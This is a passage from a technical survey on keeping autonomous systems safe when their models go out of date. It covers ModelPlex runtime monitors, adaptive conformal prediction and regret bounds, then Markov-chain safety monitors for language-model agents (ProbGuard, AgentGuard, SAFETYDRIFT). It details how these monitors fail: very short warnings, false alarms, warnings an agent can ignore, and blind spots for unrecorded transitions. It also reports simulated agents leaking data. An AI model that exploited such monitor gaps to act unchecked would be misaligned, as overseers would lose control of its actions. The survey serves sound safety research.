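Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, connect a safety proof for a model with the real system that the model describes. Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the amount of water x and sets the net inflow f. The tank holds m litres and can drain at most 1 litre per second. In the model, the controller may choose any flow with

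−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

The upper limit keeps the tank from overflowing before the controller acts again. The model also assumes that the amount of water changes by exactly f litres per second. Under these conditions, engineers can use a theorem prover to prove that the amount always stays between 0 and m.

From the same model, ModelPlex derives a formula that connects two consecutive measurements. Suppose the tank contained x litres, the flow was f, and t seconds later the tank contains x′ litres. The step fits the model if f was within the limits above, t was at most ε, neither amount is negative, and

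x′ = x + f × t

The theorem prover does the difficult work beforehand, so a running program can evaluate the formula with a few arithmetic operations. The prover also guarantees that the model allows every step that satisfies the formula.

ModelPlex uses such formulas in three monitors. If the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller acts every two seconds, the inflow may be at most 0.5 litres per second.

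- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. An inflow of 0.8 would bring the tank to 10.6 litres, so the monitor replaces this command with a safe one.
- The model monitor compares measurements. After two seconds with an inflow of 0.4, the tank should contain 9.8 litres. If it contains 9.9, a valve may be leaking, and the program switches to a fallback.
- The prediction monitor allows for small deviations in advance. If the real inflow can exceed the commanded one by 0.1, a command of 0.5 could bring the tank to 10.2 litres, so the monitor accepts at most 0.4.

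Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system is safe now if it started in a state that the safety proof covers and every step so far has passed the model monitor. Nobody needs to know how wrong the model might be in general, because the checks show that it has been right in this run.

The theorem does not cover the next step. Engineers can detect a departure from the model only through measurements, and by then the tank may already have overflowed. To rule out an overflow, they need the prediction monitor and a limit on how far the real system can deviate before the next check. Mitsch and Platzer state that safety guarantees are impossible without such a limit, but a limit for two seconds is usually easier to justify than one for a whole run.

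### What the fallback and the sensors must do

The fallback must start early enough, and it must keep the system safe whatever state the system is in when a monitor triggers it. For the tank, the fallback could be closing the inlet. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that bad commands are easier to handle than bad models because a program can discard a command before it has any effect, whereas a departure from the model has already had a physical effect by the time the monitor detects it.

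The proof that the fallback is safe also relies on a model. For example, it may assume that the inlet valve closes on command, which is false if the valve has jammed open. When the real system deviates from the model by more than the assumed limit, the fallback is still the best available way to try to reduce the danger, but it is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Some systems also lack a simple fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't stop the way a car usually can.

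The sensors must measure every quantity that the model changes, and at most ε seconds may pass between checks. Real measurements are noisy, so an exact formula would trigger the fallback constantly. Engineers therefore include the expected sensor error and disturbances in the model before proving safety. This makes the controller more cautious. If the sensor can be off by 0.1 litres, the controller has to treat a reading of 9.9 litres as a full tank.

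A sensor fault outside the expected range can defeat the monitor. Suppose the level sensor sticks while the commanded flow is zero. The readings stay constant, as the model predicts, even if a leaking valve is filling the tank.

The monitor checks commands, not the program that produced them, so the controller can be a neural network. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the formula for a simple car accepts any velocity that keeps the car's position above zero for the next T seconds, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the monitors to detect when a learning agent has left the conditions its model covers. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on a robot. Safety then depends on whether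 the physical environment matches the model, and the monitors check whether it does.

### Assumptions about a driver

A model of the environment can also consist of assumptions about people. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) studied a cruise-control program that receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. They used a model checker, which explores every possible sequence of events, to show that once the car has been in a safe situation, it never stays in an unsafe one forever without braking.

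When any combination of the four facts could occur at any time, the proof took about half an hour and covered 4,906 states. The researchers then assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at once, and accelerates only when it is safe. This reduced the proof to 1,677 states and about eight minutes, but the result then holds only if the driver behaves as assumed.

To check these assumptions on the road, Ferrando and colleagues generate a run-time monitor from the description they use for the proof. They tested the monitor on a version of the program that the driver can always override. This version can be verified only under the assumptions, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. When they caused a crash this way in a simulator, the monitor reported a violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

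The monitor in this test did not prevent the crash. The researchers say that a deployed system should respond to a violation by handing control to a human or a failsafe system, or by reassessing its safety. They also note that a violation is not always dangerous. A driver who briefly presses both pedals breaks an assumption, but the car may still be safe, and a monitor that stopped it each time would create a new hazard.

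### A guarantee that weakens as its assumptions become doubtful

The monitors described so far give a yes-or-no answer. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) develops a graded answer for systems that estimate their position from camera images. These estimates can get worse when the light or weather changes.

The method starts with recorded estimates from many positions. The researchers use these to calculate ranges for how often each size of error occurs, and build an interval model from the ranges. A model checker then finds the lowest probability that the system completes its task safely.

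Before using the system in a new environment, engineers record more estimates there. For each state, they calculate the probability that the new error frequencies lie within the old ranges. They combine these probabilities into a confidence C, and can then guarantee with confidence C that the system is safe with probability at least P. If the new environment looks different from the old one, C falls while P stays the same.

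In one experiment, a simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. In four data sets from the original environment, C was between 65% and 78%. P was 58%, although the agent succeeded every time. The researchers then shifted the estimates by at least 2.45 units. C fell to zero in all ten tests, and the success rate fell to between 3% and 51%.

The separation is clear, but the researchers left out smaller shifts, where a graded confidence would be most useful, because they could not establish whether the model still applied. C is also the median over all states, so it can be high even if the model is wrong in a few states that every run passes through. They chose the median because states with little data would otherwise dominate, but they describe their theorem as covering their most conservative method.

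Peper and colleagues run this check before deployment. If the environment changes afterwards, engineers have to collect new recordings and repeat the calculation to update the guarantee.

### Prediction ranges that correct themselves

An agent with a neural world model seldom has a formula that a monitor could check, but it can use conformal prediction, which calculates a limit on the next error from past errors. The robust version's guarantee, described in the previous section, holds after a change only if engineers know how large the change can be.

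Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the program adjust the limit as it goes. Let α be the intended share of misses, meaning observations outside the predicted range, and let a be the share of past errors that the program currently leaves above its limit. After each observation, the program calculates

new a = old a + γ × (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the observation fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers a by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises a by 0.05 points, which narrows it. The effects balance when one observation in ten is a miss.

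After T observations, the average share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT)

where a₁ is the starting value of a. If a₁ is 10%, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 observations and 1.8 points after 10,000. The bound holds for every possible sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses.

The bound above holds because a always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If a falls below 0, the range becomes infinite, so the next observation can't miss and a rises again. If a exceeds 1, the range is empty, so the next observation must miss and a falls. Each miss in excess of the target lowers a by γ overall, so the total number of misses can exceed its target by at most (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21 and fall short of it by at most 181.

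### A sudden change

Suppose a robot's position errors have been spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm, so a limit of 9 cm covers 90% of them. Then a wheel wears out, and the errors are now spread evenly between 0 and 20 cm. If the limit stays at 9 cm, 55% of later errors will exceed it.

With the adaptive rule, each miss lowers a, but even when a reaches 0 the limit is only 10 cm, the largest error on record. Reaching 0 takes about 47 observations, and about 25 of them miss, when the target allows 5. From then on, the range is infinite about 80% of the time. The rest of the time, the limit is about 10 cm and half of the observations miss. The overall share of misses is therefore the guaranteed 10%.

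This example shows the guarantee's two main weaknesses. Misses can cluster just after a change, when an agent most needs good predictions, and later ranges that are too wide to be useful can bring the average back up. A program could even meet a 90% target exactly by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

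Gibbs and Candès reduce the number of infinite ranges by ranking recent errors instead of a fixed set. As errors of up to 20 cm enter the robot's record, the program can choose finite limits that cover them. In a test on stock prices, the adaptive method used the last 1,250 trading days and stayed close to its target of 90% coverage, even for stocks where a fixed rate clearly failed, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. It also did well on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, where the fixed rate missed too often when the data moved from one time zone to the next.

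These tests are better evidence of long-run accuracy than of fast recovery. In the stock tests, Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so a cluster of 20 extra misses would lower that average by only 4 percentage points.

A larger step size shortens the cluster. With γ = 0.05, only about 2 extra misses would bring a from 10% to 0 in the robot's program. But each miss would then lower a by 4.5 points, so the ranges would swing between too wide and too narrow even when nothing changes. The best step size depends on how fast the environment changes, which is unknown.

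*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, presents a method that tunes the step size while the program runs. Its guarantee covers every stretch of a chosen length, not only the whole run. Within each stretch, the program does nearly as well as the best fixed setting for that stretch, by a measure that penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges. In 2023, Bhatnagar and colleagues extended this kind of guarantee to stretches of all lengths at once. In the same year, Angelopoulos and colleagues added a forecast of the errors, so that a program can widen its ranges before a predictable change, such as a daily peak in demand.

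None of these methods can prevent the first misses after an unforeseen change, because the data contain no sign of it until it affects an observation. The basic rule also requires observing every outcome immediately, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes to future work. A robot that cancels a movement because the predicted range is too wide never observes the outcome, so it cannot check whether the prediction was right.

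### Limiting the total loss

The conformal guarantee concerns predictions, but an agent also needs to act well after a change. Researchers measure how well it acts with dynamic regret, the total difference between the reward the agent earns and the expected reward of the best policy at each moment. That policy may change whenever the environment does.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, present a method called MASTER, which turns a learning algorithm for a fixed environment into one for a changing environment. It applies to many problems, including MDPs that restart after each episode. Let T be the number of episodes, L the number of periods without change, and Δ the total amount of change. To calculate Δ, they take the largest change in any policy's expected reward from each episode to the next, or an upper bound on it, and add these up.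 Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the MDP, their main result is that the regret is at most

min(√(LT), Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T)

The agent does not need to know L or Δ in advance, and even an agent that knew them could not achieve a better rate.

Suppose an agent runs for a million episodes with rewards between 0 and 1. If the environment changes abruptly nine times, L is 10 and the first expression gives a regret of about 3,200, or 0.3% of the largest possible reward. If the environment drifts slightly in every episode, L is a million and the first expression is useless. But if the drift totals Δ = 1, the second expression gives about 11,000, or 1.1%.

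If drift continues at a constant speed, Δ grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound on regret. The average loss per episode therefore never shrinks to zero, and it depends on the cube root of the drift's speed, as in the bound for ADWIN in an earlier section.

MASTER has to detect when a formerly bad policy becomes the best. An ordinary learning algorithm rarely tries such a policy, so MASTER occasionally starts a fresh copy of the algorithm, which explores from the beginning. Each copy maintains an optimistic estimate of the best possible reward. If a fresh copy earns clearly more than the lowest estimate so far, something has improved. If the agent earns much less than the estimates on average, something has become worse. In either case, MASTER discards what it has learned and restarts.

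### How much the regret bound is worth in practice

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) reports that researchers have found an error in the analysis of MASTER that invalidates the published proof, though the bound may still be true. Guarantees without advance knowledge do exist for simpler problems. According to Wei and Luo, two groups achieved nearly optimal ones in 2019 for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and its choices do not affect later situations.

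The bound would be of little practical use even with a correct proof. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) calculates the constants and logarithmic factors that such formulas leave out. It proves that MASTER's tests can't detect any change in runs of fewer than 1.24 billion steps. For runs of up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, MASTER's regret bound is larger than the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing. The figures of 3,200 and 11,000 above therefore show how regret grows but don't predict how much an agent will lose.

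In tests on bandit problems with five options over 100,000 steps, MASTER never detected a change and did about as well as an algorithm that restarted at random. Algorithms with standard change detectors did better. When there were ten changes, one of these algorithms raised about eight alarms on average if the changes were large, but only about one if they were small.

Newer methods build on such detectors. *DARLING* (2026) combines detection and restarts for reinforcement learning without needing to know when, how often or how much the environment will change. But *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) points out that proofs for restart methods usually assume every change is detectable. An engineer who can't put a bound on the size of the changes may not be able to justify that assumption either.

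### Why a low average loss allows a catastrophe

A regret bound limits the total regret over all episodes, but not how that regret is spread across them. A regret of 3,200 over a million episodes could come from tiny losses in every episode, or from 3,200 episodes in which the agent loses all the reward it could have earned. A low average therefore does not rule out a fatal crash in one of those episodes.

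A larger penalty for crashes does not solve the problem, because the bound applies to rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If engineers decide that a crash is as bad as losing the reward from 10,000 ordinary episodes, they have to rescale the rewards to fit that range. A crash then still lowers the reward by about 1, so the same bound allows thousands of crashes. The agent may try harder to avoid them, but it is not guaranteed to succeed.

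The theory also assumes that the agent can recover. In the main result, every episode starts afresh. For MDPs without restarts, Wei and Luo assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their best bound requires knowing in advance either L and Δ or the largest diameter, which measures how long it can take to get from one state to another. Without this knowledge, the bound has an extra term of T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million steps. A robot that has driven off a cliff can't return to its earlier states, so the assumption excludes irreversible accidents, which engineers especially want to prevent. Bayesian bounds on the harm from a single action, which a later section covers, address this problem more directly.

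### Choosing between the guarantees

| Method | What it promises | When the promise holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex | The system is safe now and, with a prediction monitor, until the next check | Every step has passed, the sensors are accurate enough, and deviations before the next check are limited | A formal model and proof, and unnecessary fallbacks |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The share of misses approaches its target | For any data, if the program observes every outcome | Clusters of misses and some uselessly wide ranges |
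| Regret bounds | The total loss grows slowly | Over long runs with limited change, if the agent can recover from mistakes | Exploration, and bounds too loose for runs of realistic length |

Only the step-by-step check can rule out a particular accident, so it takes priority when a single failure would be unacceptable. It is also the hardest to apply, because engineers have to write down a model of the danger and find a safe fallback. The two averages suit frequent errors that do little harm, such as a late delivery or a poor forecast of demand.

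An agent can use several of these methods for different parts of its task. In a warehouse robot, a verified monitor could make the robot brake before it hits anyone. Within the monitor's limits, adaptive ranges could set how much room the robot leaves around moving carts, and a learning algorithm with restarts could choose its routes. A bad route would then waste time, and a bad range might cause an unnecessary stop, but neither could override the brake.

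## What has been shown for agents built on language models?

In an agent built on a language model, the language model reads a description of the situation, decides what to do next and calls software tools to do it. Engineers may attach a monitor that uses a Markov chain to predict what the agent will do, and the agent forms its own model of how its environment works. Either model can go out of date. Researchers have tested such monitors only on small, fixed sets of tasks. There is more evidence on how well agents learn the rules of an environment, and some on how they respond when a rule changes.

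### How ProbGuard predicts unsafe behaviour

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues designed ProbGuard to intervene before an agent does something unsafe. It works in five steps:

1. Experts define the unsafe states and choose the yes-or-no questions whose answers form the abstract state. The program discards combinations of answers that make no sense.
2. The agent performs the task many times while the program counts the transitions between abstract states. The program adds 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that a transition nobody has seen yet does not get a probability of zero.
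3. From these counts, a model checker calculates each state's chance of staying safe, which is the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from there.
4. While the agent works, the monitor compares the current state's chance of staying safe with a threshold.
5. If the chance is below the threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning names the safety rule, the current state and the transition behind the prediction. The agent then reconsiders, but it can ignore the warning.

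Suppose the stove is on and the agent has left the kitchen. At each step it returns with probability 0.30, exceeds the time limit with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays away. If nothing can go wrong after it returns, its chance of staying safe is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86. The monitor would intervene if it required a chance of at least 0.9.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs.

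| Response to a low chance of staying safe | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Halt the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |

A monitor that halted runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. Halting at a threshold of 0.5 reduced unsafe runs by 47% and completed tasks by 31%, so the chain's predictions were only moderately informative. Halting at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also stopped the agent from finishing more than four fifths of the tasks it would have completed. Warnings worked much better at the same threshold. They reduced unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%, because an agent that receives an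 unnecessary warning can still finish its task.

### The driving tests

ProbGuard needs only a record of states, so it can also monitor programs that contain no language model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tried it on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. In seven simulated scenarios where the car broke a traffic law or crashed, they measured how far in advance the monitor raised an alarm. They also ran the monitor on safe drives to count false alarms.

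| Threshold | Average warning time, by scenario | Scenarios with less than 1 second | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 3 of 7 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 2 of 7 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.7 seconds | 1 of 7 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor raised an alarm on every safe drive. Its long warnings at that threshold are not useful, because an alarm that was always on would give even longer ones. Only the threshold of 0.3 is practical, but its shortest warning was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to calculate a prediction.

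An older monitor, REDriver, measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. At its strictest setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard set to 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. This comparison doesn't count false alarms, which could change how the two monitors compare.

### What 30 runs can guarantee

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also state a PAC guarantee for their chains. If the program has recorded enough runs, the predicted chance of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. The strong version of the guarantee covers all the safety properties in a broad class at once, and requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The weak version covers only the property that the monitor checks, and requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving.

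The experiments used 30 runs, too few for either version to apply, as the researchers acknowledge. Hoeffding's inequality also gives the lower figure of 185 for estimating a single probability this precisely. With 30 runs, it allows an error of about 25 points. Even 10 points is a lot for a monitor with a threshold of 0.9, because a predicted chance of 0.86 could then mean a true chance of 0.96.

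The strong guarantee needs so many runs because small errors in transition probabilities can cause large errors in the prediction. The conditioning number, B, limits this effect:

error in the predicted chance ≤ B × largest error in a transition probability

In the stove example, if the true probability of exceeding the time limit is 0.06 instead of 0.05, the chance of staying safe falls from 0.86 to 0.83. An error of 1 percentage point in the first probability therefore causes an error of about 2.4 points in the second.

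Apollo runs ten control cycles per second, so a car's abstract state rarely changes from one cycle to the next. Suppose the car reaches safety with probability 0.000006 per cycle, crashes with probability 0.000001, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its chance of staying safe is again 0.86. If the true probability of a crash is 0.000002, just one in a million higher, that chance falls to 0.75.

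B was between 1 and 481 for the household chains and between 10 million and 100 million for the driving chains. Engineers would therefore have to know each transition probability in the driving chains to within one in a hundred million. The required number of observations grows with the square of B. Even when B is 10 million, ProbGuard's formula gives more than ten million years of driving in each state.

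For driving, they therefore settled for the weak guarantee and used plain frequencies, without adding 1 to the counts. This makes the number of runs manageable, but the chain assigns zero probability to every transition missing from the recorded runs. If no recorded drive includes a particular kind of crash, the monitor cannot predict it.

The guarantee has other limits that more runs would not remove. It assumes that the agent and its environment keep behaving as they did in the recorded runs, and ProbGuard does not update its chain during operation. The guarantee also does not cover errors from a poor abstraction, such as one that leaves out elapsed time.

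The warnings can also create a mismatch. The chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, so the chain's predictions may be too pessimistic for an agent that has just received one.

### A monitor that keeps learning

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that updates its model while the agent works. The monitor records each tool call as a transition and estimates the probabilities of a Markov decision process (MDP) from the observed frequencies. A model checker then recalculates quantities such as the agent's chance of success and the expected number of steps until it finishes.

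Koohestani demonstrates the idea on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. For example, if the expected number of steps becomes very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and the monitor could stop it before it spends more money.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani does not measure whether it prevents failures or how quickly it adapts to a change. If it uses plain counts, it will adapt more slowly the longer it has run. Developers also have to define the states by hand.

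### Predicting data leaks

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. It may read customer records, save some of them in a working file and then email the file to someone outside the company. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a Markov chain to predict such leaks.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels, from "safe" through "mild", "elevated" and "critical" to "violated". The first two facts are the highest values so far, so the state includes some of the agent's history.

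They collected 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks by an agent based on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

With a single chain for all the tasks, the probability of a violation within five steps was 46% from "mild" but only 30% from "critical". This happened because the chain mixed different types of task. Agents at the mild level were often working on communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while the critical level occurred in every type of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each type. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance was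 below 5% at every level.

On 72 runs kept out of the training data, the monitor detected 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 53% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38% of the safe runs. When it was also given the three most recent actions, it detected 58%, but its false alarm rate rose to 47%.

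However, the type of task could explain nearly all of the monitor's success. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task, without looking at what the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's rates were 95% and 12%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the chain can distinguish safe from unsafe runs of the same type.

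A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one. A Markov chain that also used the previous level predicted the next one correctly 82% of the time, up from 75%, but the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates did not change.

The violation rates may also be too high. The rules are based on which tools the agent used, not what it wrote, so an email can count as a leak even if the agent removed the sensitive parts. Dhodapkar and Pishori's finding that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation follows from the chain's design. The chain has no state for a finished task, so a run can end only in the "violated" state.

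### When engineers replace the language model

Switching to a new language model may suddenly change an agent's behavior and leave the monitor's chain out of date, but few studies have measured this directly. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 19 tasks with Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, and found almost the same pattern as with Sonnet. The probability of moving from "mild" to "violated" in one step was 11.6% with Haiku and 11.9% with Sonnet, and both had a 60% violation rate in data handling. They suggest that the tasks and tools may matter more than the model, but say their sample is too small to establish this. Haiku's 60% comes from three violations in five runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%. Both models also come from the same company.

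Models from different companies can respond similarly to a new rule but differently when an old rule returns. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changed the rule for which group of tools an agent should use from A to B to C, then back to A. When the new rule C took effect, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 responded in much the same way. Opus directed about a third of its tool use to the right group and kept using others. After the return to A, Opus directed 97% to the right group and switched back more cleanly than GPT-5.5. An engineer who compared the two models only on new rules might wrongly conclude that they were interchangeable.

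Models with similar scores can also behave differently. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's own analysis, examines 160 recordings of two models that both scored below 1%. Opus 4.7 tended to adopt a wrong theory quickly and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. A chain learned from one of these models would probably have predicted the other's actions badly.

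An agent's behaviour can also change while its language model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a case with GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compresses long histories so that they fit in the context window.

Engineers usually know when they change a model or a setting, so they don't need a detector to find when it happened. They can treat the old chain as out of date and record new runs before they rely on the monitor again. A guarantee like ProbGuard's weak one would require at least 185 new runs per task after every change.

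### How well do agents learn the rules?

The agent's own model of its environment is harder to examine because much of it is hidden inside the language model. A test can ask the agent to predict what it will see, but an agent with a poor map may still predict well on familiar paths, as in the taxi-route experiment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called WorldTest that avoids this problem. The agent first explores an environment without a goal or reward. It then receives a task in a modified version of the environment and is scored only on what it does there.

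Their benchmark AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, which include plant growth, sandcastles and the game Nim. Each world comes with three tasks:

- **Prediction:** The agent sees a partly hidden sequence of events and chooses the correct ending from six options.
- **Planning:** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.
- **Change detection:** One rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to name the first step at which its observations no longer fit the old rules. A late answer earns partial credit, while an answer that is too early earns nothing.

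Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better than the models in every world and on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, whereas each model had one attempt.

People also explored differently from the models. They spent about an eighth of their actions restarting the world and another eighth doing nothing, while no model spent more than 7% on the two together. Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. Both actions are useful for experiments, because waiting shows what the world does on its own and restarting lets a player change one action while keeping everything else the same. People often repeated similar sequences of actions before and after a restart, which suggests they were running such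 experiments.

The models also had trouble revising their beliefs. In some prediction tasks, they detected that new observations contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered using those rules.

Newer models are far better at learning rules. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports 99.9% with a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. With that setup and its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

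Astra often wrote down its model of a game, recording the objects, their positions and the effects of each control in a compact notation of its own. When it could also run code, it built small simulators. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program for navigation, another for combat and a third for moving patrols. A fourth program checked the fidelity of this run-time model by comparing its predictions with what happened in the game.

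Smaller systems can use the same approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent used short series of actions to test its theories about a game, and it kept files of confirmed rules and rejected theories. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a competition based on ARC-AGI-3.

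### Do agents notice when a rule changes?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed, deterministic mechanics. A high score shows that an agent can learn rules quickly, but not that it will notice when a rule it relies on stops working.

*EvoBelief* (2026) tests this in a two-room world. The agent has to choose one of three keys to open a locked door and fetch a box from the other room. Only the blue key works for the first 20 episodes, and after that, without announcement, only the green key works. The red key matches the colour of the door but never opens it.

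The EvoBelief agent stores what it has learned as rules that new observations can refute. When the blue key stopped opening the door, the agent dropped its rule about the key, experimented again and adopted a new rule once tests had confirmed it. Its success rate then returned to the earlier level. An agent with a frozen world model rarely succeeded in the two harder versions of the task, which had additional hidden conditions. Success there depended on discovering the hidden rule, so the change was not the only cause of its failures. The change was also easy to notice, because a key that fails to open the door is an immediate and unambiguous sign.

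*AdaExploreBench* (October 2026), a harder test, places agents in environments whose hidden rules drift and leaves them to decide when and how much to explore. It concludes that current agents are still limited in both exploring and adapting, even though its environments are much simpler than real ones.

Part of the problem may be that agents stop experimenting once they find something that works. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), people tried more varied strategies from one episode to the next, while agents more often reused what had worked before. An agent that does this will notice when its strategy fails, but not when a better one becomes available. Agents also made the opposite error of not fully recognising which parts of their knowledge still applied. They often learned more slowly when only the layout or the characters of a game changed, even though the rules stayed the same.

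An agent can also know a rule and fail to act on it. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol in games where several agents share resources. It measured how many hidden rules each agent knew separately from how much reward the agent earned, and found that agents did not always use the rules they discovered. A low reward after a change may therefore mean that the agent missed the change, or that it noticed the change but planned badly.

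*EvoArena* (2026) tests agents on the kinds of changes that occur in everyday work. It turns existing agent tests into sequences of versions in which software interfaces, program code or a user's preferences change over time. The agent has to work out what has changed and adapt, while keeping the habits that are still correct.

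## What if the true environment fits no model the agent can hold?

Engineers might prefer to build an agent without a model so that an outdated one can't mislead it, but this may not work. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting. Several theorems, however, suggest that an agent that is capable enough must contain a model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it. That model can also go out of date, and engineers may not know where to look for it.

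### Must a good controller contain a model?

The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970) presented in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. The system's state and the regulator's response to it together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same one always occurs.

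Under the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes chooses one response and sometimes another in the same state. If the responses lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the one whose outcome is already more common overall, so it is not optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds complexity for no benefit. The simplest optimal regulator's response is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

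That is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator would qualify if it merely copied the system's state, or if it did the same thing in every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the state directly, which leaves out the hard part of modelling. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper overstates their theorem, because they note that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are unnecessarily complex.

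In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a replacement for the original good regulator theorem. They show that if an agent can keep a system within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates from its sensors. But these beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones to the same agent.

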